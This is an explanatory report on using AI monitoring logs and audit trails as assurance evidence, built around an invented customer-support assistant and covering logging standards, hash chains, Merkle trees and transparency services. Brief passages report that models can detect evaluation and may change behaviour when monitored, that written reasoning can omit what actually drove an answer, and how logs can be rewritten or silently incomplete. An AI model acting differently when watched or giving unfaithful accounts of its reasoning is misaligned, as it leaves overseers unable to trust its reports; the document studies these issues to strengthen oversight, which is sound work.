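# Monitoring records as assurance evidence for the trustworthiness, transparency and accountability of AI systems

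## What assurance evidence is and what monitoring can supply

Monitoring records are the event logs, measurements, alerts, incident files and periodic reports produced while an AI system is in use. Most of them exist because engineers need them to keep the system running. Some can also serve as assurance evidence, which is information that supports a stated claim about the system and that someone other than the operator can check. Regulators, business customers and people with complaints want such evidence because they cannot watch the system at work.

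ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a technical specification from a European standards body, gives the example of an invented company, ACME Support Solutions. ACME's assistant summarises incoming customer messages ("tickets") and drafts replies for a human agent. The main risk is that names, email addresses or phone numbers appear in the summaries or the logs. ACME therefore forbids readable personal data in both, and scans for it every week and whenever it deploys a new version.

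### Claim, criterion, evidence and parties

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the field's vocabulary standard, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. Auditors tend to use the word for the confidence itself, held by someone who did not run the system. That sense fits better when one organisation has to pass evidence to another.

Either reading requires a claim, which ISO/IEC/IEEE defines as a true-or-false statement that a defined property stays within limits, for a given time and under given conditions, with a limit on the uncertainty as well. "The assistant is trustworthy" does not meet this definition. A claim for ACME might be that between 1 July and 1 August 2025, version 1.4 put readable personal data into no more than a stated share of its outputs and log entries. Changing the dates, the version or the share would change the evidence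 required.

A criterion is the benchmark for judging the claim. ACME has two criteria that differ slightly, as its written requirement forbids all personal data but its numerical threshold allows a little. Anyone who reads "conformant" in an ACME report needs to know which criterion was used.

Accountants have worked out the remaining parts in most detail. ISAE 3000 is the international standard for assurance about anything other than past financial accounts. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022) reproduces it. The standard separates the thing under judgement, such as the assistant's behaviour in July, from the information about it, such as ACME's report on that month. In an attestation engagement, the operator measures and the auditor concludes whether the operator's information is free from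 material misstatement. An accurate report of a terrible month can therefore pass, so the auditor's approval is not a verdict on the assistant.

There are three parties to such an engagement, as ICAEW's *The five elements*, a guide from the English and Welsh chartered accountants' institute, explains: the party responsible for the information, the practitioner who examines it and the intended users of the result. At least one user must be someone other than the responsible party. ACME's engineers may gain well-founded confidence from their own dashboard, but nobody has given them assurance in this sense. (How much confidence the practitioner offers, "reasonable" or "limited", depends on how far the testing went.)

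Much monitoring evidence is never reviewed by an auditor. A client may read ACME's incident report and decide on its own whether to believe it. Even then, the party that produces the evidence knows more about how the records were made than the party that relies on it, and usually has a stake in how they look.

### Logging, monitoring, testing and audit

Logging is the automatic recording of events, while monitoring is measurement. The US standards agency NIST defines monitoring broadly. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) include any type of measurement or information gathering from the time a system enters at least partial operation. That definition covers even data collection alone, but logging is still worth distinguishing from monitoring because the assistant could log every ticket for a year without anyone measuring anything.

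Testing before release differs from monitoring in that the tester chooses the inputs, often knows the right answers, and works before anyone depends on the system.

In an audit, someone compares evidence with criteria and takes responsibility for a conclusion. The distinction between auditing and monitoring is not fully settled. Participants in NIST's workshops asked what the difference was, and Rao and colleagues list it as an open question. ETSI deliberately combines the two in "continuous auditing", where software collects measurements, compares them with thresholds and updates a conformity status, in place of an auditor's periodic interviews and document reviews. On ETSI's self-assessment path, the company that provides the system also reviews the report and records the status. This is useful as monitoring against set thresholds, but it lacks the separate practitioner that the accountants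 insist on. ETSI's third-party path, where an outside body examines the same results, comes closer to an audit.

### Three aims that one record may not serve equally

People ask for monitoring evidence for three purposes. Trustworthiness concerns whether the system behaves as its operator claims. Transparency concerns whether outsiders can see how it behaves. Accountability concerns whether anyone can trace an act to a person or organisation that must answer for it.

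ETSI treats transparency and accountability almost as one. Its argument is that continuous, traceable documentation keeps AI operations visible and so lets stakeholders hold operators to account. The two come apart quickly in practice. Suppose the assistant writes this line (invented here, like ACME itself):

```
2025-07-15T10:42:07Z  ticket=48213  model=1.4  action=draft_reply  pii_found=no  account=support-shared
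```

The line is useful for assessing trustworthiness because it links one result of the scan for personal data to one version of the model. A few thousand such lines would give a leak rate, though its accuracy would depend on the scanner's.

A monitoring record does little for transparency. The customer who sent ticket 48213 cannot see the record and would learn almost nothing from it. In ETSI's scheme, the audit logs go to the body that assesses conformity, while affected people get public summaries, so someone has to turn the logs into summaries before any outsider sees more.

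The line is no use for accountability. The whole support desk shares the account, so nobody can find out which agent received the draft or sent the reply. The line also doesn't record who approved version 1.4. A signed release approval would show who approved the version and when, but not whether the summaries are any good.

One fix is to log the agent's name and the full text of the draft. This would help accountability and let a checker test the scanner, but it would also fill the log with personal data, which ACME's requirement forbids. Rao and colleagues heard the same worry from practitioners, who wanted to know how to review system logs without invading users' privacy.

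### What the assistant leaves behind

ETSI lists sources of evidence for development and for operation. Applied to the assistant, and sorted by the moments at which someone is likely to ask for them, they look roughly like this:

| Moment | Records | What they help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Test results, training settings, data samples, configuration, model weights, the approved plan of what ACME will measure | What ACME undertook, and for which system |
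| Routine use | System and security logs, tickets and drafts, error rates and response times, weekly scan results, assessment reports | How the assistant behaved with real customers |
| Update | Change log, new weights and configuration, a scan at deployment | Whether earlier results still apply |
| After an incident | Incident and breach reports, corrective actions, any change of conformity status | What went wrong and what ACME did about it |
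| Retirement | Archived measurements and reports | Whether anyone can still answer a late complaint |

The last row is partly inference. ETSI counts decommissioning as part of a system's life but gives no separate list of evidence for it, only general rules on archiving. In the example, ACME keeps its scan evidence for 180 days, so a customer who discovers a leak a year later may find the company's "conformant" report but not the evidence that supported it.

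ETSI's list for operation names user input, system outputs and intermediate data, but it does not expressly include what the human agent did with the draft either. If a reply goes out with a stranger's phone number in it, ACME would need a record of what the agent did to tell whether the assistant put the number there or the agent pasted it in.

### Six tests of evidence

Financial auditors judge the quality of evidence by its relevance and reliability, as set out in the audit evidence standard of the Irish audit supervisor, IAASA (2023). Collecting more logs therefore does not make up for doubts about their origin. The profession is still adapting these ideas to digital records. In August, IAASB (2026), the international standard-setter for auditing, proposed a new definition of audit evidence and stricter requirements for evaluating its relevance and reliability.

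For machine-made records "reliability" covers too many different failures to be much use as a single word. Splitting it up gives six tests in all:

- **Relevance.** Does the record bear on the claim? The assistant's response times have no bearing on leaks of personal data.
- **Accuracy.** Does the recorded value match what happened? A scanner that misses misspelt names will write "no" when the answer is yes.
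- **Completeness.** Do the records cover every event that the claim covers? An hour in which the assistant kept drafting and the logger was down is a hole in the July figures.
- **Integrity.** Has anyone altered or deleted a record since the system wrote it?
- **Timeliness.** Did the system make the record close to the event, and is it recent enough for the decision at hand?
- **Independence of source.** Does the evidence come from someone without a stake in the result? In the self-assessed version of the example, ACME runs the assistant, scans the logs and writes the report.

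Passing one test does not make up for failing another. An intact log can still have been inaccurate from the start. Customer complaints have the advantage of coming from outside ACME, but they come only from customers who noticed a problem and bothered to write. Participants in NIST's workshops similarly said that most users ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users respond.

### What NIST found about the state of monitoring

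The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary expressly excludes assurance of a service in ongoing operation, which is the case that matters most for a deployed AI system. Practitioners have not yet filled this gap. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of its March 2026 study AI 800-4, describes AI monitoring as "vast and fragmented".

For that study, Rao and colleagues held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 invited outside experts, and one for 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium and other attendees. Their appendix puts total attendance at over 250, but its own figures add up to 216. They also reviewed papers that described monitoring in real use or advanced the methods for it, starting with 23 and expanding to 87. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme.

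This produced six categories of monitoring. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure. Human factors monitoring examines how people interact with the system, including whether it is clear to them. Security monitoring looks for vulnerabilities to attack and misuse, and compliance monitoring looks for departures from laws and standards. The last category, large-scale impacts, covers wide downstream effects, including whether the system promotes "human flourishing".

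For the assistant, the weekly scan would fall mostly under compliance, and a check on whether the assistant's summaries are correct would fall under functionality. None of the six definitions covers who must answer for an act, but among the study's open questions, participants ask who should be responsible for monitoring and for remedying incidents.

The main finding is that best practices, validated methods and common terms are still "nascent". The detailed findings describe problems that correspond closely to the six tests. Participants found it unclear what to monitor (relevance). Correct answers to compare live outputs against are often late, costly or unavailable (accuracy and timeliness). Logging across distributed infrastructure is fragmented (completeness). One participant asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures are so common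 (independence).

This is testimony, and Rao and colleagues present it as such. They did not measure how often monitoring misses a fault or compare methods. Their literature search stopped in June 2025. People who work on monitoring will naturally agree that it matters, so their consensus on this is weak evidence. Their admission that they lack validated methods deserves more weight.

The study also covers only the AI system and the components it directly interacts with. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop had already made a wider proposal in *Position*. They argued that governments should join up three kinds of information: how companies integrate and use models, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents and impacts follow. They wanted this because assessing impacts requires causal connections between use and harm. Those connections could be lost for a system like ACME's. If the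 model came from a supplier, the supplier might see the traffic, ACME the drafts, and ACME's client the complaints, so none of them alone could trace a leak from start to finish.

### Why tests before release cannot stand in for evidence from use

Rao and colleagues give several reasons, some stronger than others, why collecting all this in July is worthwhile even if ACME tested the assistant thoroughly in June.

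One problem is that AI outputs typically vary even when the input stays the same, so a tester who ran each ticket once has seen only one of many possible summaries. The tester can fix this by running each ticket fifty times.

The variety of real use is harder to deal with. Customers will paste in whole email threads, other people's signature blocks or half a bank statement, while a test set contains only the cases its writers thought of. People's behaviour around the system also changes. Agents who read every draft carefully in the first week may be approving them with little checking by the third month, which no test of the model in June could have detected.

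An assurance claim covers a stated period and stated conditions, so a test in June supports a claim about July only if we assume that conditions in July resemble those of the test. New versions, customers and habits make that assumption less reliable, and evidence from use is the only way to check it.

Rao and colleagues cite the finding that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them, so good behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to behaviour afterwards. They also cite warnings that a system aware of monitoring could change its behaviour under monitoring. Records from use have the advantage of covering the acts that actually affected people, but they are open to the same problem.

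Testing is still necessary, and NIST treats it and monitoring as complements. A tester can provoke rare and dangerous situations that may not come up in a year of ordinary tickets, and can do so before anyone gets hurt. Monitoring detects problems after they occur. When ACME's weekly scan finds a phone number in a summary, an agent may have sent it to the wrong customer six days earlier.

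## What an AI system must record for its behaviour to be checked later

Suppose the customer who sent ticket 48213 complains three weeks later that the reply contained a stranger's phone number. ACME finds the log entry for that ticket, which contains the time, the version and a scan result of "no". The scan result was evidently wrong, and ACME cannot tell from the entry where the number came from.

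A fuller log would have several entries for the ticket, with a shared trace number to connect them. These lines are as fictional as ACME, and they leave out the date:

```
10:42:05.112Z  trace=7f3a  event=ticket_in    input=tickets/48213/3
10:42:05.940Z  trace=7f3a  event=tool_call    tool=order_lookup  customer=C-2291  result=timeout
10:42:06.480Z  trace=7f3a  event=fallback     used=order_cache/C-1874
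10:42:07.318Z  trace=7f3a  event=draft_reply  system=1.4  model=m-0620  config=c-93  output=drafts/91177
10:42:07.655Z  trace=7f3a  event=pii_scan     scanner=2.2  pii_found=no
10:49:51.020Z  trace=7f3a  event=review       reviewer=staff-17  action=sent_unchanged
```

ACME can now see what probably happened. The order lookup timed out, the assistant fell back on a stored order, and that order belonged to customer C-1874 instead of C-2291. Staff-17 sent the draft unchanged, so nobody on the support desk added the number. To confirm this, ACME would still have to open draft 91177 and check that the number in it is C-1874's.

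### What each field is for

| Field | Question that stays open without it |
|---|---|
| Time | In what order did things happen, and which release was live? |
| System and model version | Which other customers had replies from the same version, and does the current one still have the fault? |
| Configuration | Did someone change the instructions or settings while the model stayed the same? |
| Input, or a reference to it | Was the phone number already in the customer's message? |
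| Output | Did the assistant write the number, and would a better scanner have caught it? |
| Tool calls | What did the assistant look up, for which customer, and what came back? |
| Human review or override | Did the support agent add the number, miss it or never look? |
| Error and fallback | Was the assistant working normally at the time? |

The version number in the table, "1.4", refers to ACME's own software. If a supplier provides the underlying model and updates it, the assistant may behave differently under the same version number, so the entry needs a separate field for the model.

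A one-line change to an AI system's standing instructions can alter every draft it produces. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) want companies to treat prompts, search indexes, tool definitions and safety rules as versioned assets, so that each change has a recorded author and date. They ask only for enough detail to tell when a change in configuration plausibly explains a change in results, not for a record of every minor setting.

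Timestamps have to be precise enough to put events in order. *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (iTeh Standards), the November 2025 draft of the international standard on AI system logging, requires each timestamp to be as accurate and precise as the type of event calls for. It also recommends that the order of entries match the order of events where technically feasible. If the clock on ACME's order server ran two seconds fast, the timeout would appear after the draft, and the assistant would seem to have used the stored order for no reason.

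Seven minutes and 44 seconds passed between the draft and its dispatch, but the review field doesn't show whether staff-17 spent that time reading the draft. The field is more informative across many tickets. In a hospital scenario that Ojewale and colleagues invented, clinicians use an assistant to draft visit notes, and some follow-up care is then delayed. The investigators want to know how often clinicians accepted drafts with minimal edits.

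### Two draft standards on logging

Under ISO/IEC 24970, risk determines which events a system should detect, which of those are relevant and which it should log. The standard sorts logging triggers into three groups. Operation covers software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and user requests and their outcomes. Automated monitoring covers problems that monitoring software detects, such as bias, drift, attacks or inputs from outside the system's domain. Human oversight covers manual interventions and audits. At ACME, the timeout would be an operational trigger, a sudden run of tickets in Portuguese might set off automated monitoring, and a support agent's decision to discard a draft would count as human oversight.

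According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the German electrical engineering association's summary of the draft, some information must be logged and some is recommended. Logs must record error codes and messages, the severity and impact of errors, and the state of the system. They must also record how the system handled the error, including retries, fallbacks, notices to users, escalation and recovery. The list also includes times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers.

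This would have helped ACME with ticket 48213, where a lookup failed visibly. It helps less with the faults most typical of language models, such as a fluent draft that contains an invented refund policy. Such a draft raises no error code, so ACME could find it later only if it had also logged ordinary requests and their outcomes.

An annex to the draft gives a non-binding example of an information model, which specifies the fields in a log entry and how to structure them. The main text also allows entries to take many forms, from structured data to a screenshot. An entry can include a timestamp, a source, an event code, the recorded content and a severity level. Two companies could therefore both follow the standard and still produce logs that no single tool can read.

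The draft is stricter about documentation. The system's technical documentation must explain and justify the criteria for choosing events, the precision of timestamps and any limits due to storage or privacy. It must also specify what happens in situations such as the log's memory filling up. This documentation may be more useful to an outside checker than extra log entries. If ACME's July log contains no fallback events, that could mean none occurred or that nobody had set the system to log them, and a checker can tell which only from the documentation.

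The European draft, EN 18229-1, builds on the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the international standard as supplying the technical specification and the European one as connecting it to the EU's AI Act, whose Article 12 requires automatic logging in high-risk systems. The May 2026 text in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, which turns some or all of that document's content into requirements. The European draft adds that logging must help identify situations that create a risk or amount to a substantial modification, support post-market monitoring, and let deployers monitor operation. It has extra rules for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

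Its definition of an "event" includes an expected change that does not occur, so a reply that goes out without the usual review is something to log. Traceability, in the context of Article 12, means that the logs allow an authority or the provider to reconstruct enough to verify that the system ran as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. This is a modest aim, because a system can meet both conditions and still cause harm. On 15 July the assistant was running the released version 1.4 and drafting replies to tickets, as intended, when it sent out a stranger's phone number.

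Neither document appears to have been published as a standard by late 2026. Smith reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached final draft, the last stage before publication. The German standards body DIN still listed it as a project in mid-November on its page *Artificial intelligence*. StandICT.eu, a site that tracks standards, still listed it as a final draft in early December on its page *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, although such listings can be out of date.

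EN 18229-1 is further behind. Its enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment, opened on 28 May 2026, and in early September StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* still showed it as a draft. iTeh Standards gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. It could come sooner, because the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have decided that AI standards may skip the final formal vote after a positive enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, when the vote is skipped, comments from the enquiry are left for the next version. It is not yet clear whether EN 18229-1 will skip the vote.

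### Joining events to approvals and changes

The log for ticket 48213 records that the assistant used a stored order, but not who decided that this was acceptable when the lookup failed. Ojewale and colleagues designed their audit trail for questions like this. In another of their scenarios, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage, and a complaint arrives months later. The bank needs to know which version and instructions were live and who had approved them, but that information is spread across experiment trackers, deployment logs, configuration files and email threads.

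Their remedy is a single chronological record that treats human decisions as events in their own right. The record begins before release. If a company trains its own model, the record lists the sources of the training data, their licences and the training runs. If the company buys a model, the record lists which model, on what terms and who owns the project. It then covers the evaluation results, the decision to release with any conditions, the live configuration, and later the periodic checks, incidents and repairs.

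Decisions take three forms. An approval authorises an action such as a release. A risk waiver permits a departure from the usual controls, limited in time or scope. In an attestation, someone vouches for a statement, such as that an evaluation was complete. Each has a named owner, a reason, the identifiers of the models or deployments it applies to, and references to supporting documents. At ACME, a waiver might show that the head of support had allowed the use of stored orders until 1 August because the order system kept failing, which would change who has to answer for the leak.

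Every entry has the same few fields: an event identifier and type, the time, the system, the actor, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, free-form details, and codes that reveal later tampering. A particular sector can add its own rules. It might require an approval before any completed deployment, and software could then check all the entries for deployments that lack one.

The proposal comes with a working Python library that records training runs and live requests and lets managers enter decisions from a command line. This shows that a developer can build such a trail. Ojewale and colleagues call the overhead modest but give no measurements, and they leave the study of how auditors and developers would use a trail to future work. A manager could also enter the same stock reason, such as "reviewed, low risk", for many decisions in a row, and the trail would still record it.

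### AI agents and their written reasoning

ACME's assistant drafts one reply and stops, whereas an AI agent (a program, unlike ACME's human agents) pursues a task through many steps, calls tools and may hand parts of the work to other AI agents. In a report on managing the risks of such systems, a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus research agenda on AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) define auditability as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a task and afterwards.

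Developers of AI agents should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and "reasoning traces". These traces include how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. Developers should also give users a way to inspect what the agent did on their behalf. Deployers should protect the logs and set alerts on them. Where several AI agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep the record of their actions coherent.

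Records are hardest to keep coherent when an AI system acts through another company's systems. For example, if ACME's assistant issues a refund through a payment firm and logs in with a support worker's password, the payment firm's records will show that a person made the refund. Bengio and colleagues report a growing consensus that an AI agent should instead act explicitly "on behalf of" someone, with credentials that identify both the agent and the user and set out what the agent may do. Some AI agents exist for only a few seconds, so their credentials have to be short-lived too.

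OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already cryptographically signs its outgoing web requests, so that the receiving site can tell them from an impostor's. The payment firm could use such a signature to verify that the refund request came from ACME's assistant, but not that the customer was owed a refund. To check that, an investigator has to trace the request back to ACME's own log.

Ojewale and colleagues suggest a way to link records when companies won't share raw logs. Each company publishes a signed pointer to the relevant log entry, along with a few harmless details such as the model version. An auditor can then confirm, without reading the customer's messages, that the payment firm's refund and ACME's entry 7f3a belong to the same chain. To learn why the assistant made the refund, the auditor would still need access to the messages or to someone who had read them.

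Reasoning traces are the least certain evidence among the records Bengio and colleagues ask for. Many models write out a chain of steps before they act, and a log can prove that the model produced that text, but not that the steps caused the action. The model generates its reasoning in the same way as any other output, and a plausible account of a decision can leave out the factor that determined it.

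A model's written explanation can leave out something that influenced its answer. In a 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". The pattern swayed the models' answers, but their explanations systematically failed to mention it. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how often today's models do the same. Even so, a record-keeper cannot tell from the text alone whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer.

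Bengio and colleagues list "causal attribution" as part of auditability, whereas Ojewale and colleagues concede that an audit trail shows the sequence of events but not their cause. The second position is easier to defend, because finding a cause requires changing the suspected factor and seeing whether the behaviour changes. ACME could rerun ticket 48213 fifty times with the stored order and fifty times without it. To do so, it would need the original input, the configuration and the exact model version, which is a further reason to log them. The supplier would also have to still offer that version.

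Reasoning traces are still worth keeping as leads. If the assistant had written "lookup failed, using stored order", an investigator would have known within a minute what to test. A log of tool calls is stronger evidence when the tool's server writes it, because the log doesn't depend on the model's account of what it did.

### Cost, scattered records and personal data

The points so far all favour logging more, but the ISO/IEC draft acknowledges that logging adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down. Ojewale and colleagues expect a busy system to generate millions of records. At 5,000 tickets a day, six entries per ticket would give ACME about 11 million a year. Short entries like those above take up little space, but the full text of every ticket, draft and retrieved order takes far more and has to be searchable.

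One answer is to record less often. The ISO/IEC draft lets the frequency of logging vary with the situation, so a system might log more during a cyberattack. ACME could keep a short entry for every ticket and the full text of one ticket in a hundred, chosen at random. This sample would be good for estimating how often drafts leak personal data, but nearly useless for investigating a single complaint, because there is only a one per cent chance that ACME kept the text of ticket 48213. If ACME kept the text of every ticket that raised an error, it would have the text of this one. It would still need the random sample to estimate how many leaks occur in tickets that raise no error.

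Ojewale and colleagues propose shared identifiers to link records that sit in different systems and use different names for the same thing, a problem that more storage does not solve. These identifiers only work if every component passes them on. If one old order system dropped the trace number, the chain of records for ticket 48213 would break at the step that mattered.

Personal data is the most awkward constraint on what to record. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs themselves become targets for attackers, since they can contain users' inputs and the details of tool calls. Ojewale and colleagues therefore favour metadata over raw text. Their trail can hold a redacted summary or a hash (a short code computed from the text, which changes if the text does) and point to a fuller record under stricter access control.

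A hash lets ACME prove that the draft now in its archive is the one the assistant wrote. But if ACME deletes the draft, no one can recover its contents from the hash. Hashing also doesn't safely hide short items such as phone numbers, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match.

Access rules apply to the text that remains. In VDE's summary of ISO/IEC 24970, a governance scheme determines who may read, write or delete logs. Third parties get access only if they have permission and can guarantee the logs' confidentiality, integrity and availability, their secure storage, and their secure deletion when no longer needed. Ojewale and colleagues would also log each access. They worry too about the staff whose work is recorded, since a field that shows how long staff-17 took over a draft is equally useful for managing staff-17. ACME could limit such use by keeping the list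 that links codes to names outside the support department.

Privacy and evidence conflict most directly over how long to keep logs. VDE reads the ISO/IEC draft as reserving long-term storage for logs that some law or regulation requires. The European draft favours longer storage where a harm is irreversible, requiring the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. ACME's assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, so this rule may never apply to it. But leaking a phone number is also irreversible, and ACME keeps its scan evidence for only 180 days.

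A possible compromise is to delete the text of tickets and drafts after 180 days and keep the entries without that text for longer. A customer who complained after a year could then still learn which version drafted the reply, that the draft used someone else's order and that a member of staff sent it unchanged. But nobody could check whether the phone number had been in the draft. The remaining entries would also still contain customer numbers, which are personal data as long as ACME can link them to people.

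## How to show that records are complete and unaltered

Whoever runs a system usually also writes its records, so ACME keeps the log that would show whether ACME leaked a phone number. A client who reads the six entries for ticket 48213 therefore has to ask whether they are the same six that the software wrote on 15 July.

Someone at ACME might have altered an entry, for example by changing C-1874 to C-2291 so that the assistant appears to have used the right order. Someone might have deleted the fallback entry, or the software might never have written it. ACME might also show one version of the log to the client and another to a regulator, which engineers call equivocation. Cryptography deals well with alteration and deletion, and with equivocation if outsiders help, but it does very little about entries that were never written.

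### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry covers both the entry and the hash before it. Writing H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data, the hash of entry *n* is

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value. In the Python library by Ojewale and colleagues, this is the word "GENESIS".

If someone edits entry 3, the fallback, a checker who recomputes its hash gets a result that differs from the stored h₃. If the editor also replaces h₃, entry 4 fails the check, because h₄ depends on the old h₃. Repairing h₄ makes entry 5 fail, and so on to the end of the log. Removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain in the same way.

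An editor with full access can recompute every hash from entry 3 onwards in a fraction of a second, and the new chain will pass the check. The editor can also cut off the last few entries undetected, because the shorter chain is still valid. Replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail only if the checker already has the latest hash from somewhere the editor cannot reach. Ojewale and colleagues make this claim without the condition. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for controlling what AI agents may do, which provides the latest hash so that operators can store it elsewhere. The paper states that only such an outside copy can expose a rewrite of the whole log.

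### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

To check one entry in a chain, a reader has to replay the others, including other customers' tickets. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. Take the six entries for ticket 48213 and the first two for the next ticket:

```
                    root
            /                 \
        h1-4                   h5-8
       /    \                 /    \
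    h1-2    h3-4           h5-6    h7-8
    /  \    /  \           /  \    /  \
   h1  h2  h3  h4         h5  h6  h7  h8
```

The bottom row holds the hashes of the eight entries. Each hash above that row is computed from the two directly below it, so the root depends on all eight entries.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, ACME gives the client the entry and three hashes: h4, h1-2 and h5-8. The client then

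1. hashes entry 3 to get h3,
2. combines h3 with h4 to get h3-4,
3. combines h1-2 with h3-4 to get h1-4,
4. combines h1-4 with h5-8 to get the root.

If the result matches the root the client already holds, entry 3 is in the log in exactly this form. The client can check this without reading any other entry.

Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of a million entries needs twenty hashes, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, and a year of ACME's log (about 11 million entries) needs twenty-four.

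However, the proof is only as reliable as the root. If ACME supplies the entry, the hashes and the root together on the day of the dispute, it could have created them all just beforehand.

### Signatures, timestamps and witnesses

ACME can sign each root with a private key, which lets anyone with the matching public key confirm that the root came from ACME. ACME cannot later disown the root, but nothing stops it from signing a second, different one.

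To get a trusted timestamp, ACME sends the hash to an outside timestamping service, which returns a signed token with the time. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) names RFC 3161 as the internet standard for such tokens. If ACME had its root stamped every midnight, it could not rewrite the entries of 15 July after the complaint arrived in August without contradicting the token. It could still have rewritten them at eleven that night, before the root was stamped, so a shorter interval between stamps leaves less time for undetected changes. It could also have had two different roots stamped each midnight.

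Someone outside ACME therefore has to keep the roots where several readers can compare them. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* argues more generally that outsiders must still trust the operator if an append-only log is within the operator's own "trust domain".

Certificate Transparency, a system used in website security, is a working precedent. Browsers rely on certificates to check that a site is genuine, but a careless or compromised issuer can certify an impostor. Under Certificate Transparency, issuers submit certificates to public append-only logs built as Merkle trees, where site owners can look for certificates they never requested. The logs also provide consistency proofs, which show that new entries were added without changing or removing old ones. Such proofs stay small even for large logs. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier design that needed 3 kilobytes of proof for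 a log of 80 million events.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has generalised this approach as Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes how an issuer signs a statement and sends it to a "transparency service". The service checks the signature and checks the statement against its published admission rules. It then adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt, a signed proof that the statement is in the log. Anyone who trusts the service's key can check the receipt offline. The statement can contain a hash in place of a sensitive document, so ACME could register its nightly root without revealing any tickets.

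The client and the regulator have to compare the roots they hold to detect equivocation. If the same service signed two different roots for a log of the same length, they have proof of misconduct that the service cannot deny. Engineers call the routine exchange of such roots "gossip".

SCITT's examples concern software components, so a log of an AI system's behaviour would be a new use, though the IETF working group's page, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, lists a seven-page draft on receipts for agent sessions among its related documents. Birkholz and colleagues warn that registration proves only that an issuer produced a statement, which may be false. They also warn that issuers can register some statements and withhold others, and they advise readers to reject any statement that comes without a receipt. A client can follow this advice for a document it has received,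 but the advice does not help it detect log entries that ACME never wrote.

### Storing the record before acting

An honest operator can also lose entries. When software writes to a log, the operating system often holds the data in memory before writing it to disk. If the server crashes just after the assistant delivers a draft, the draft may survive without its log entry.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that checks each request to an AI system against a written policy, records the decision and returns a signed receipt stating whether the record is "durable". In the two durable modes, the prototype acknowledges a decision only after the operating system confirms that the record has reached storage. In a third mode, called buffered, it replies sooner and marks the receipt as not durable. If a write fails, the prototype stops to avoid continuing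 with a gap in the log.

Beshane measured the cost on an Apple M4 Pro computer. With four parallel threads and prompts of 2,048 bytes, the medians over twenty runs were:

| Mode | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check with no record | 0.001 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Signed record, buffered | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Durable, data synchronised | 16.0 ms | 240 |
| Durable, full synchronisation | 16.0 ms | 244 |

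Waiting for the disk therefore cut throughput by a factor of more than 110. Extra threads did not help, because the prototype writes records one at a time to keep them in order. Going from one thread to eight left durable throughput at about 243 requests a second and raised the delay from 4 to 32 milliseconds. The cryptography took little time by comparison. The prototype built and signed a Merkle tree over 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds.

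At that rate, the system could process ACME's 30,000 daily log entries in about two minutes, and nobody on the support desk would notice a 16-millisecond delay to a draft that takes two seconds. A service with thousands of requests a second would need another design. The figures come from a single machine with one simple policy and no network. Beshane's previous paper on the system reported performance that the released code did not reproduce. The new paper makes narrower claims and includes a test procedure fixed in advance.

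A client who keeps a receipt can later challenge the operator to produce the matching record. But the prototype lacks much of what makes a public transparency system trustworthy, with no public log, outside witness, gossip or procedure for revoking a stolen key. The operator could therefore drop records before sealing them into a tree, show two clients different histories, or restore an old copy of the whole log. The prototype also accepts, without checking, what the caller reports about which model ran, who the user was and what time it was.

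### Why a valid chain can still mislead

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the software that writes the log is at fault. They studied harnesses, the programs that pass messages between a model and its tools and record what happened. They added a hash chain to one coding harness, then made the harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add a sentence the model never produced in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

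Records can also have gaps without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects certain replies from the model, such as those with several tool calls at once, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs with the unmodified software, this left gaps in 19 records, all of which looked complete.

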